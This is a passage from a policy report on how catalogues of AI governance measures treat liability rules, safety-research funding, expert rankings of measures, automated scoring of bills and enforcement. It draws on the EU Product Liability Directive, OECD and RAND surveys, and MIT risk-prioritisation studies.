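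A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken certain precautions, such as an outside audit. If the agent's seller had passed its audit, the owner would have to sue one of the other firms or bear the €3,000 herself. In return, the public gets precautions before any harm occurs. A safe harbour is also close to a requirement that developers take those precautions, so a catalogue could reasonably file it under risk management.

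The sixth option is a no-fault compensation scheme, in which a fund pays the owner without anyone deciding who was to blame. This is probably the quickest way to get her the money, but it gives companies little reason to be careful unless riskier companies pay more into the fund.

### How the law stands

The European Commission proposed changes to both fault-based and product liability in September 2022. Kahn (2022) reported in *The EU is crafting liability laws for A.I. products that cause injuries* that the EU's justice commissioner thought the existing product rules needed updating for opaque AI software.

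The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. The EU withdrew the proposal in early 2025, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) notes. A fault-based claim over the photographs would therefore depend on ordinary national law.

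The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates to 23 October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products, expressly including software, that companies place on the market after that date. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or has broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Duties in other laws can therefore help a claimant, even though those laws don't provide compensation.

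The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. The defence may matter for general-purpose models, because their capabilities sometimes surprise their developers.

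The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI harm, so most claims go through state tort law. According to Haykel, the makers of self-driving cars avoided liability in most US cases. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot system, the first verdict of its kind in the country. The Transparency Coalition's *10 states have AI liability bills filed and we're tracking them all* tracks state bills from 2025 that would create a duty of care for AI.

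A federal discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Ordinary law can already deal with some simple cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal ruled for Moffatt in 2024, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The new EU directive wouldn't have helped him, because his loss was purely financial.

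### Where the catalogues put liability

The OECD lists liability first among its priorities, but it asks only for clear rules. It expects that clarity about who is responsible will reduce uncertainty for developers, businesses and consumers. Its summary does not specify whether liability should be fault-based or strict, or whether it should fall on developers or deployers. A law could be clear and still leave nearly all losses with the victims, though this would hardly serve the OECD's other aim of accountability. To compare countries on this priority, a researcher would need to record at least who pays and what the victim has to prove.

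In a list for UNESCO, Gutiérrez treats liability as an approach to legislation and groups compensation with fines and criminal penalties. The closest group in AGORA is "incentives for compliance", in which Arnold and colleagues include fines, subsidies and better access to public contracts. The threat of damages fits this group well when a law creates a duty and lets victims sue over it, but less well when a law only specifies who pays for harm, because there is then no separate requirement to comply with.

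A bigger problem is that AGORA leaves out general tort law, though it can include a state bill on an AI duty of care. The revised Product Liability Directive is a borderline case. Its articles cover products and software in general, and it mentions AI mostly in the preamble, which carries little weight under AGORA's screening rules. A researcher who relied on the archive could conclude that the EU has no product liability rules for AI, when it has rather demanding ones.

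The MIT taxonomy has no subcategory for liability. The closest is user rights and recourse, for which Saeri and colleagues give examples such as appeal processes and "remediation protocols". A company could provide all of these without owing anyone money. The subcategory also concerns users, and the owner of the photographs never used the agent. The taxonomy mentions legal safe harbours as an example of third-party system access, but these protect outside researchers who test a model in the public interest rather than shielding developers from claims.

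Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, give an idea of how much this leaves out. They took 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted what companies, courts and others had done in response, and the team compared these responses with the MIT taxonomy. They ended up adding four categories:

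- corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, including lawsuits
- financial, economic and market controls, including compensation
- avoidance and denial

They say the gap exists because the MIT taxonomy describes controls that an organisation can plan and carry out itself, whereas courts, regulators and markets act on the organisation from outside. Denial is missing because it doesn't reduce any risk.

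The language model could classify the responses in 6,893 of the entries. Depending on the database, 22% to 24% of these involved court or law enforcement action, and 13% to 16% involved financial or market responses. Both shares probably overstate how common such responses are for AI failures in general, because journalists report lawsuits but rarely hear about a company quietly fixing its software. The label for court action also covers criminal cases and lawsuits that have only been filed, so it doesn't show how many victims received compensation. Even so, a taxonomy of responses to AI harm would miss a good deal if it left out courts.

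The added categories also have some boundary problems. Court-ordered damages get two labels, one for the court's intervention and one for the money, while a voluntary refund gets only the second. The written rules put a regulator's fine under regulatory action, but one worked example also labels a $10 million fine as compensation. Anyone using these labels to count compensation would need to exclude fines, which normally go to the state.

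Schwab and colleagues deliberately leave out liability. Their four areas of governance follow a sequence from anticipating harm to notifying the authorities once it has occurred, and compensation would be the natural next step.

### Could liability do most of the work?

Legislators can write liability rules without knowing which precautions work. This is useful for general-purpose AI because the evidence on safeguards is still thin and the models change quickly. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for effective precautions, including against risks that no regulator has thought of. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on AI risk, similarly argues that liability affects the incentives of producers and users, and that good incentives can encourage safer systems.

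Liability rules also compensate victims. The European Student Think Tank's *Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises the EU's AI rules for concentrating on prevention and offering little to people AI has already harmed. This argument would hold even if the threat of damages deterred nobody, because prevention will sometimes fail.

There is less agreement about who should pay. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, wants to place most of the liability on developers, because thousands of other companies only pay to use their systems. This makes sense for a fault in the model, which the shop in the photograph case could neither detect nor repair, but less sense if the shop ignored the instructions or gave the agent a password it didn't need. Dividing responsibility according to control would be fairer, but the victim would have to find out who controlled what.

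Liability works less well when losses are very small or very large. Nobody is likely to sue over $31.43 of eggs. If the same fault cost a million customers that much, the total would be over $31 million, but the developer might pay very little unless the customers could combine their claims. A company also can't pay more than it owns. A developer with €10 billion that risks causing €100 billion of damage faces at most a tenth of the possible cost, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance can help, but insurers also limit what they cover. The difficulty with very large losses is a serious weakness for general-purpose AI, since the worst risks are a large part of the argument for regulating it.

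Some harms also have no obvious claimant. If fabricated news stories make voters trust real ones less, it is hard to identify who suffered a particular loss or which model caused it. Courts are slow too. The Tesla verdict came about six years after the crash, and a general-purpose model may be obsolete long before a case about it ends.

Liability can also interfere with other measures, such as incident reporting. A report could help a victim prove a claim, which gives companies a reason to report less or more vaguely. Legislators could stop claimants from using the reports in court, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence. A catalogue that lists incident reporting and liability as independent measures won't show this conflict.

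Liability seems better suited to supporting other rules than to replacing them. It works best when the victim can trace a loss that is large enough to justify a claim and small enough for the company to pay. For very large or widely spread harms, governments probably need duties that apply in advance. Haykel also favours looking for combinations, but the combined measures can work against each other. A generous safe harbour, for instance, removes much of the compensation that strict liability would provide.

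### Safety research as a public measure

The OECD wants governments to fund research on explaining AI systems, aligning them with human values, accountability, and methods of evaluating capabilities that could lead to incidents or dangerous uses.

In the photograph case, a grant might pay a university to study how to keep agents within their permissions. The researchers would have to find a method that works, developers would have to adopt it, and it would have to keep working as models improved. Any of these steps could fail, and success might take years, so it is hard to show how much a particular grant has reduced risk.

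The main argument for public funding is that safety research benefits companies that didn't pay for it. If one developer discovers a better way to control agents and publishes it, its competitors can use it too, so each company has a reason to do less of this research than would be best for everyone. Public research can also give regulators expertise that doesn't come from the firms they regulate. But companies own most of the leading models and the computers that run them, and outside researchers may need access to these as much as they need grants. If so, funding will achieve little without rules on access.

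### How inventories record the funding

Inventories can record public research as an amount of money, a programme or an institution. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, notes in its table of proposed AI bills whether each one provides money. For a bill on voluntary reporting about the workforce, the entry is "No direct appropriations." This is useful because Congress often creates a programme in one law and funds it in another.

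AGORA mainly records programmes. The Emerging Technology Observatory illustrates its tag for government support of research and development with grants for smart-city transport projects under the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Another law in the same set, the IOGAN Act, directs the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting manipulated content, which is much closer to the kind of research the OECD means. A third allows but does not require officials to set up testbeds for trustworthy AI.

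Counting documents tagged for research support would give the transport grants the same weight as the work on manipulated content. Government support was one of the most common strategies in the laws Congress enacted from 2020 to early 2025, but fewer of these laws dealt with risks or harms, so the strategy's popularity is poor evidence of interest in safety. Someone looking for safety research could combine the tag for research support with tags for risks such as reliability, then read the remaining documents.

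Public research can also be classified under less obvious headings. A new institute may count as an institution, even if it spends most of its budget on research. A grant that rewards companies for following a law may count as an incentive. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2024* (2025), a comparison from an Indian think tank, assesses funding for AI infrastructure under "Promotion of Innovation". If safety research went there too, it would be grouped with spending on more powerful systems.

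The MIT taxonomy has no category for safety research funding, so the proposal for government AI institutes went unclassified. The taxonomy's definition of a mitigation doesn't clearly exclude research, since a successful programme eventually reduces risk. But the categories cover only the work of building and running an AI system, and a government grant isn't part of that work.

Popchanovska and colleagues started from incidents, but still none of their nine new subcategories is for research funding. This is understandable, because news reports about a chatbot's mistake rarely mention grants awarded in response. Schwab and colleagues set aside spending on computing, skills and industrial strategy because they study only rules that reduce risk. Funding for safety research has features of both the spending they exclude and the rules they study, since it is public investment aimed at reducing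 risk.

### What governments spend

The following amounts come from governments' own budgets and announcements.

| Government and year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2023 | £100 million to begin with | A taskforce on frontier AI that became the AI Safety Institute |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | £15 million at launch | The Alignment Project, which funds outside research |
| Canada, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | The Canadian AI Safety Institute |
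| United States, fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10 million | The US AI Safety Institute |

Adding these figures together, even in one currency, would be misleading because they measure different things. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, the British £100 million was a starting sum for a new organisation, and the American figure is a ceiling for a single year. Budgets also show planned spending, which may differ from what a government eventually spent.

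The money also pays for different things. A safety institute does research, tests companies' models and advises ministers, and its budget doesn't necessarily separate these tasks. The Alignment Project is closer to pure research funding, but it has partners outside the British government, including the Canadian institute and several companies. Some partners contribute computing power instead of cash. A catalogue that included both the project's total and the Canadian institute's budget might count some money twice.

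The definition of safety can make an even larger difference. The C$50 million for the safety institute was part of a C$2.4 billion Canadian package for AI, most of it for computing power. A catalogue that recorded all public spending on AI would show a figure 48 times as large as one that recorded only the institute. But the institute's budget understates funding for safety research, because universities also study AI safety with ordinary research grants that don't have "safety" in the title.

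In 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Someone who searched a database for "AI safety institute" could wrongly conclude that both countries had stopped funding this work.

### Which principles have room for both measures?

Whether a catalogue has room for liability and research funding depends mostly on the principle it uses to sort measures.

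| Sorting principle | Liability | Research funding |
|---|---|---|
| What a company does, as in the MIT taxonomy | Lost, apart from some help for users | Lost |
| Stage in a model's life | After deployment, if anywhere | Lost, since research need not belong to any one model |
| Response to an incident, as in Popchanovska and colleagues' scheme | Kept | Lost |
| Content of AI-specific documents, as in AGORA | Kept only if the law deals specifically with AI | Kept, but mixed with other support for AI |
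| Resource that government uses, as in Hood's scheme | Kept under authority | Kept under treasure or organisation |
| Who acts and by what means, as in Maas's review | Kept | Kept |

The last two principles can classify both liability rules and research funding because they don't assume that the developer is the one acting. Sorting by actor and means works better for liability, because a catalogue can list the legislature that writes the rule, the court that applies it and the insurer that prices the risk. Hood's scheme can't classify an insurer's own decision to charge careless developers more. The two principles work about equally well for research funding, but either kind of catalogue would need a separate field for a grant's purpose, to distinguish grants for controlling AI agents from grants for making them more capable.

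## How do catalogues decide which measures come first?

Most of the catalogues described so far sort measures without ranking them, but a legislator who has time for only two or three bills needs to know where to start. Counting how often each measure appears doesn't help much, because frequency doesn't show importance, as Saeri and colleagues warn about their 831 mitigations. Most existing rankings come from asking experts, and they depend a good deal on exactly what the experts were asked.

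### The OECD's two scales

The OECD began surveying its Expert Group on AI Futures in August 2023. The survey had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", which the OECD later called policy options. OECD staff gathered the items from their own research and earlier events, and group members suggested changes before the survey opened.

Members gave each item two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD described some of the points on each scale, and the table gives shortened versions of those descriptions.

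| Score | Importance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In no way important for governments | Governments have no meaningful way to act, even together |
| 4 | Somewhat important | |
| 5 | | Like-minded governments could have some effect, but success may be partial, uncertain or unusually costly |
| 8 | Among the most important issues | |
| 10 | The most important issue | Like-minded governments could almost certainly succeed almost completely on their own |

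For importance, members had to consider how large an item's effects could be and how probable they were. For actionability, they considered complexity, technical ability and money, preferably over the next 10 to 20 years. They also had to assume that political will existed, so a measure that no parliament would pass could still score high if it would be easy to carry out once passed. But a measure that needs the cooperation of rival countries would probably score low, because the question was about what a group of like-minded countries could do.

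The OECD then plotted the average scores on a chart with four quadrants. It renamed three of them after the first presentation.

| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| High importance | "Heightened attention needed" (at first "dedicated attention needed") | "Policy opportunities" (at first "low-hanging fruit") |
| Low importance | "Not high priority" (at first "not worth it") | "Nice to haves" |

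For each item, the OECD also calculated the variance, which measures how far the members disagreed. An option with an average of 7 might have received a 7 from everyone, or a 10 from half the group and a 4 from the other half. The variance is 0 in the first case and 9 in the second. A government might reasonably treat these cases differently, but a ranking by averages would not distinguish them.

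### From 67 solutions to ten priorities

OECD staff presented early results to the group in September 2023. More responses arrived afterwards, so the OECD left the scores out of its record of the meeting and promised final results in two reports, one about solutions and AI governance.

By June 2024 the plan had changed. According to the OECD's record of that month's meeting, the list of solutions had 66 entries, and a single draft report listed the ten most important risks, benefits and policy options. Group members could comment on the draft, and a working party of government delegates would then review it. The OECD published the final version that November.

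The drop from 67 solutions to 66 options is small and may only reflect editing. The step from 66 to ten matters much more, and the OECD doesn't explain it in its meeting records. The ten could be the options that scored highest on importance, those that did well on both scales, or those that staff and members chose after discussion. The records also omit the number of members who answered the survey.

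Most of the ten priorities are broader than a single option, so OECD staff probably combined several options under one heading. If so, a priority has no score of its own, and anyone checking the ranking would need to know which options went into each priority.

The records contain one explicit selection rule, which OECD staff used to sketch desirable and undesirable futures for discussion rather than to decide which measures come first. They started with the 20% of items that scored highest for importance and kept those in the top half of the actionability scale.

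### How the rule changes the order

An example with invented scores shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a group of experts gave three measures these average ratings:

| Measure | Importance | Actionability | Importance × actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain uses of AI | 8.6 | 3.5 | 30.1 |
| Liability rules | 8.0 | 6.5 | 52.0 |
| Disclosure duties | 7.2 | 8.4 | 60.5 |

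Ranking by importance puts the ban first, then liability, then disclosure. Ranking by the product of the two scores reverses that order. The rule that OECD staff used for their futures puts liability first, if all three measures are important enough to pass its first test. The ban fails the second test because its score of 3.5 is in the bottom half of the scale.

The same expert opinions can put any of these measures first in a weighted average, depending on how much weight importance gets. Disclosure comes first if importance gets less than about 70% of the weight, liability if it gets between 70% and 83%, and the ban if it gets more than 83%.

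Multiplying the scores gives roughly a measure's expected benefit if actionability is roughly the chance that the measure will succeed and the importance score leaves that chance out. The OECD had asked members to consider probability when they rated importance, so a member who doubted that a ban would work might have marked it down on both scales. Multiplication also assumes that a score of 8 means twice as much as a score of 4. The OECD describes an 8 as "among the most important issues" and a 4 as "somewhat important", and it is not obvious that the first is twice as important as the second.

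The quadrants avoid this arithmetic but give less information. If the dividing lines are drawn at 5, liability and disclosure are both policy opportunities, in no particular order, and the ban needs heightened attention. A line at 5 would probably also leave the lower quadrants nearly empty, because experts are unlikely to suggest many items they consider unimportant.

The exact wording of an option matters too. At the September meeting, members seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful, but that stricter control over the release of models might help. Yet limits on harmful uses are among the OECD's final ten priorities. A survey item worded only as "bans" would have combined these proposals, making its score hard to interpret.

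### What the experts said about their own survey

Members generally liked the survey, but one of their objections was that low actionability means only that members expected a measure to be difficult, not that it is a low priority. The OECD agreed to make this clearer. This is a reason not to multiply the scores, because governments may need to start earliest on a measure that is important but difficult. The ban in the example might take years to negotiate, while disclosure could wait a year without much loss.

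Some members also thought that people had favoured what they already knew. They thought some answers about AI safety might have been stronger because the topic is easy to grasp. They suspected that familiarity also explained why risks scored slightly higher on importance than benefits. Any ranking of policy measures could plausibly have this problem, since most raters will be unfamiliar with a new proposal. But this doesn't mean that safety scored too high. Experts might know more about safety because it matters, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

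Other members wanted to change the questions. The survey included little about how fast AI might develop, which matters because governments can respond more easily to gradual change. Some members wanted to rate funding separately rather than as one part of actionability. They also wanted to ask whether cities, businesses and communities would adopt a solution.

The group suggested that, to deal with disagreement, the OECD could repeat the survey later to see whether opinions had changed, or have members debate a disputed topic until they agreed on a fair description of their disagreement. In June 2024 one member also suggested surveying experts outside the group on AI safety topics, particularly academics and people from civil society, because governments and other bodies already consult companies regularly.

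### Do experts think the measures would work?

The OECD's importance scale combines many things, including how serious a problem is and how much a measure would help. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, published in November 2024, addresses the narrower question of whether a measure would reduce a given risk. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to judge 27 mitigations from the literature, and 76 took part. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They judged the mitigations against four areas of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination.

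Three measures had the most agreement from experts. Incident reporting combined with sharing security information had 70% to 91% agreement. Pre-deployment risk assessments and pre-deployment third-party audits each had agreement from more than 60% of experts in every area.

Experts also chose their own top-ten combinations of measures, and each of the three leading measures appeared in more than 40% of these. That minimum is only slightly above the 37% expected if experts had picked ten measures at random from a list of 27.

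The results are evidence that these measures had broad support among specialists in late 2024, but they don't rank the measures precisely. Even if all 76 experts had answered every question and were a random sample of their fields, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Many other measures also did well, so small differences between them mean little. The sample wasn't random, since three-quarters of the invited experts didn't take part, and those who did may have been keener on regulation. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

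The share of experts who think a measure would work also doesn't show how large its effect would be. If 90% of experts think an incident-reporting duty would reduce a risk, they could still expect a modest reduction, while a measure that splits experts evenly might be much more powerful if it worked.

The experts also had to assume that each measure was mandatory, that companies carried it out well and that competent authorities oversaw it. These assumptions make the answers easier to compare, because everyone is judging a good version of the measure, but they also leave out many of the ways real measures fail. Third-party audits probably benefit from the assumptions more than most measures do, since a government can require audits long before there are enough qualified auditors.

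### A newer survey with a harder question

Since 2024, the EU has included versions of all three leading measures in its code of practice. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a newer survey from RAND, an American research organisation. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. All 24 participants were US-based experts on AI technology and policy.

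The results look quite different from those of 2024. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a summary of the RAND study, the experts found nearly all of the 11 approaches they considered desirable, but doubted that mandatory measures were feasible in the current US political environment. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks seemed the most promising. ThinkTankWeekly lists 16 experts where RAND lists 24, so its other details need checking against the full study.

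The two surveys may be compatible. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that a measure was already mandatory, which removes the problem that worried the RAND group most. An expert could believe both that compulsory audits would work very well and that Congress won't require them. The first opinion helps a legislator decide what to aim for, and the second helps them decide what to try this year. The second also goes out of date faster, since a serious incident or an election could change what is politically possible.

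The RAND experts also expected measures to be more effective for some groups than others, with average ratings of 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without malicious intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. This makes sense, because a developer has a reputation and assets to lose, while a criminal who already ignores the law may not care about one more duty. A ranking with a single score per measure would not show these differences.

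Measured effects would be better evidence than either survey, but Bengio and colleagues found that such evidence is limited. It is also hard to collect. For example, a new duty to report incidents will usually increase the number recorded, because companies start to disclose problems they previously kept to themselves. Simply comparing the years before and after the law would therefore make a successful measure look harmful.

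### Ranking risks instead of measures

Another approach is to find the worst risks before choosing measures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method for this on a much larger scale. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, the same group whose ratings of sectors Hung and colleagues compared with US documents. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

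The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but for most questions each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, and could spread them widely if unsure. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democracy around the world.

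Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
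|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

MIT's project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 were still above 5%, and five were still above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

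The order within the top five means very little, because the severity scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale and the intervals for catastrophe overlap. These intervals describe uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not about the risk itself. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do, and that those who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The comparison between risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, although these effects could be stronger for some risks than for others.

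The ranking of risks also depends on what experts are asked. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, regardless of their field, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it ranked only 20th by severity. Their concern may reflect things the severity scale missed, or people may worry more about risks they meet in daily life.

### The gap between a ranked risk and a ranked measure

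The experts did not rate individual measures. Saeri and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, noting that they did not ask which measures would work, which ones governments should adopt, or what the measures would cost.

The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the best available measure would lower this to 19%. Another has an 8% chance, and a measure that costs the same would lower it to 4%. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, a ranking of risks would put the first well ahead, but the second measure would do four times as much good.

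A measure can also affect several risks. Leaving aside other benefits and harms, its value is roughly

value of a measure = (expected harm without it − expected harm with it), added up over all risks, − cost

The study estimates the first term for 24 risks. For the second term, it has only the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, which is a whole package of measures. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the package very brief to avoid influencing the answers with numbers that would be hard to interpret, so one expert may have imagined stricter testing and another a new international treaty.

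MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online tool for exploring the results, has a "Change" column that shows how much the package lowers the severity of each risk. The reductions in the chance of catastrophe were about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and racing. Differences between risks in this column may mean that some are easier to reduce, but they may also arise because a risk that starts high has more room to fall, or because some mitigations are already under way. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

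The study helps identify who should act. For most risks, experts gave the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable. These ratings support placing duties on developers, but they don't show which duties a legislator should choose. They are consistent with liability rules, audits and incident reporting.

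MIT goes further on its page and attributes three implications to the experts: stronger mitigations, rules with enforcement, and more international coordination. The argument for rules is reasonable, since a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. But the researchers added that argument to the ratings, so a catalogue shouldn't record it as the result of a vote by 272 experts.

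Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study in which experts would judge how effective mitigations are and how easy they are to carry out. Combined with the existing risk ratings, the results could fill much of the gap, especially if the experts all rated the same precisely worded measures.

### Scoring the text of proposals

All these methods need experts' time, which is a problem when legislators produce hundreds of bills. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built software that scores a proposal's text automatically. It covers five policy areas: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Each area has several weighted variables, 31 in total.

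The software splits a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns each passage, and the definition of each variable, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each variable, the software keeps the score of the passage that matches it best, and then takes a weighted average:

score for a policy area = sum of (weight of each variable × its best match in the document)

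For California's SB 53, the incident reporting variable has a match of 62.7 and a weight of 15%, so it adds 9.4 points to the safety score. Testing has a lower match, 55.7, but adds 13.9 points because its weight is 25%. The seven safety variables together give SB 53 a score of 55.3.

Carvão and colleagues based the weights partly on how prominent each topic was in 91 model policies and partly on their own judgement and that of 24 experts they interviewed. The experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise and mostly commented on the list of variables. Incident reporting was not very prominent in the policy texts, but the researchers gave it more weight because the experts supported it. Weights that follow the texts have the same problem as frequency counts, since common provisions get more weight whether or not they work. The researchers acknowledge this and publish the weights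 so that others can change them.

### How well the scoring performed

Carvão and colleagues first tested whether each model policy scored highest in the area they had assigned it to. They report that 73 of the 91 did, or about 80%, but their published scores seem to give 69. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the same policies helped shape the variables and weights.

The results were much worse for safety, the area most relevant to general-purpose AI. In the published scores, only nine of the 20 safety policies scored highest on safety. These 20 policies averaged 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety. Some overlap is natural because both areas include cybersecurity. Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as a finding about how legislators write AI policy. That may be partly right, but someone who used the software to find safety policies would miss more than half of them.

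Some individual scores are also hard to accept. SB 53 appears twice in the set, as a safety policy and as an industrial policy, and its safety score is 55.3 in one entry and 43.9 in the other. It also scores 48.4 on antitrust, higher than the two oldest major US antitrust laws, the Sherman Act (41.2) and the Clayton Act (47.7). The definitions refer to antitrust in AI, so a modern law about AI probably gains points just for its vocabulary.

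The team compared the software with six commercial language models that were current in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, gave SB 53 a 62.8 for safety and a zero for antitrust. Carvão and colleagues think such models focus too much on a text's main theme and miss its secondary ones. This may be true of some laws, but for SB 53 the zero seems more accurate than 48.4. The software's scores mostly fall between 40 and 65, and its developers accept that the embedding method may cause some of this bunching.

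A larger test used 883 American documents from AGORA. The software and two commercial models put broadly similar numbers of documents into antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but their numbers differed for safety and national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of accuracy, because two systems can each assign 100 documents to a category without choosing the same ones. The team compared only some of the results with AGORA's own tags, in a manual spot check.

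Carvão and colleagues stress that even perfect scores wouldn't show which proposal to adopt first. The software measures how relevant a text is to a topic and doesn't distinguish a passage that requires audits from one that exempts companies from them. The scores could help a legislator's staff find bills worth reading, but the staff would still have to judge the bills.

### Cost

None of these methods gives a separate figure for a measure's cost. The OECD counted money as part of actionability, along with complexity and technical ability. Saeri and colleagues assumed that mitigations would be cost-effective but did not specify any mitigations, and Carvão and colleagues scored only the text.

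Cost could easily change a ranking. In the invented example above, multiplying importance by actionability gave disclosure a score of 60.5 and liability 52.0. If a government divided these scores by cost to compare value for money, liability would overtake disclosure once disclosure cost about 16% more than liability. Most early cost estimates have a margin of error well above that.

Who pays also matters. A disclosure duty may cost the government little and companies a lot, while a research grant does the reverse. Liability costs depend on how many people sue, which nobody knows in advance. A single cost column would hide these differences, so a catalogue would do better to record public and private costs separately, even as rough ranges.

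### Interaction between measures

Experts usually rate measures one at a time, but governments adopt several. Suppose an audit and an internal risk assessment would each prevent half of all serious incidents. If they work independently of each other, a quarter of the incidents remain. If they prevent the same incidents, half remain, and the second measure adds nothing. A ranking based on each measure's separate effect would put both near the top in either case.

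The top-ten combinations in the 2024 survey come closest to addressing how measures interact. They show which measures experts would like to have together, but a popular measure will appear in many combinations even if it adds little to the others. Testing for interaction would mean asking experts about the same measure twice, for example how much audits would help in a country with incident reporting and in one without it.

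Measures can also weaken each other, as when the fear of lawsuits makes companies report fewer incidents. One expert Carvão and colleagues interviewed worried that many provisions together could counteract the effect of any one of them. The researchers' scoring could make this worse, because a bill that covers more variables usually scores higher. Legislators who wanted to raise a bill's score would have a reason to add provisions, whether or not they worked well together.

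### Order of adoption

A measure's rank also differs from when it needs to be introduced. An incident-reporting duty achieves little until an office exists to read the reports. Compulsory audits need qualified auditors and some agreement on what to check. Experts might give auditor training a low score because it prevents no harm by itself, even though it may have to come before a measure ranked near the top.

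Some measures also produce information that improves later ones. A regulator could use a year of incident reports to learn which failures are common, then require tests for them. Starting with detailed testing rules might still be right if the danger is urgent, but the first version would probably be worse. A government that expects rapid change has less time to learn from one measure before it adopts the next, which is one reason the OECD's experts wanted more attention to the speed of AI development.

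A catalogue could record much of this without a new survey by listing what each measure requires first, such as a regulator with certain powers, a technical standard or a budget. Governments with different institutions could then work out different sequences from the same list. For example, a country that already has a strong product safety regulator could introduce incident reporting almost at once, while another might have to spend its first year setting up a regulator.

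## How do catalogues record whether a measure can be enforced?

The experts who rated measures for Uuk and colleagues had to assume that competent authorities oversaw each one. Anyone who catalogues real laws has to find out whether such authorities exist. A duty to report serious incidents does little if nobody can penalise a company for not reporting, and two countries can word that duty identically when only one of them has a regulator able to impose penalties. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that loose definitions of AI regulation can leave the public feeling safer than it is. A catalogue could create the same false impression if it lists binding and unenforceable rules together without marking which are which.

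Catalogues deal with enforcement in four ways. The table's example is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents.

| How the catalogue records enforcement | Where | What a reader learns about the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Most lists of options and mitigations | That governments could adopt such a duty, or that companies could report voluntarily |
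| As a tag | AGORA | That the Act contains some incentive to comply |
| As a score | A 2026 forum study | How strongly the Act as a whole addresses a given risk, from 0 to 3 |
| As fields for each provision | Schwab and colleagues | That the provider must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and that a fine can follow if it doesn't |

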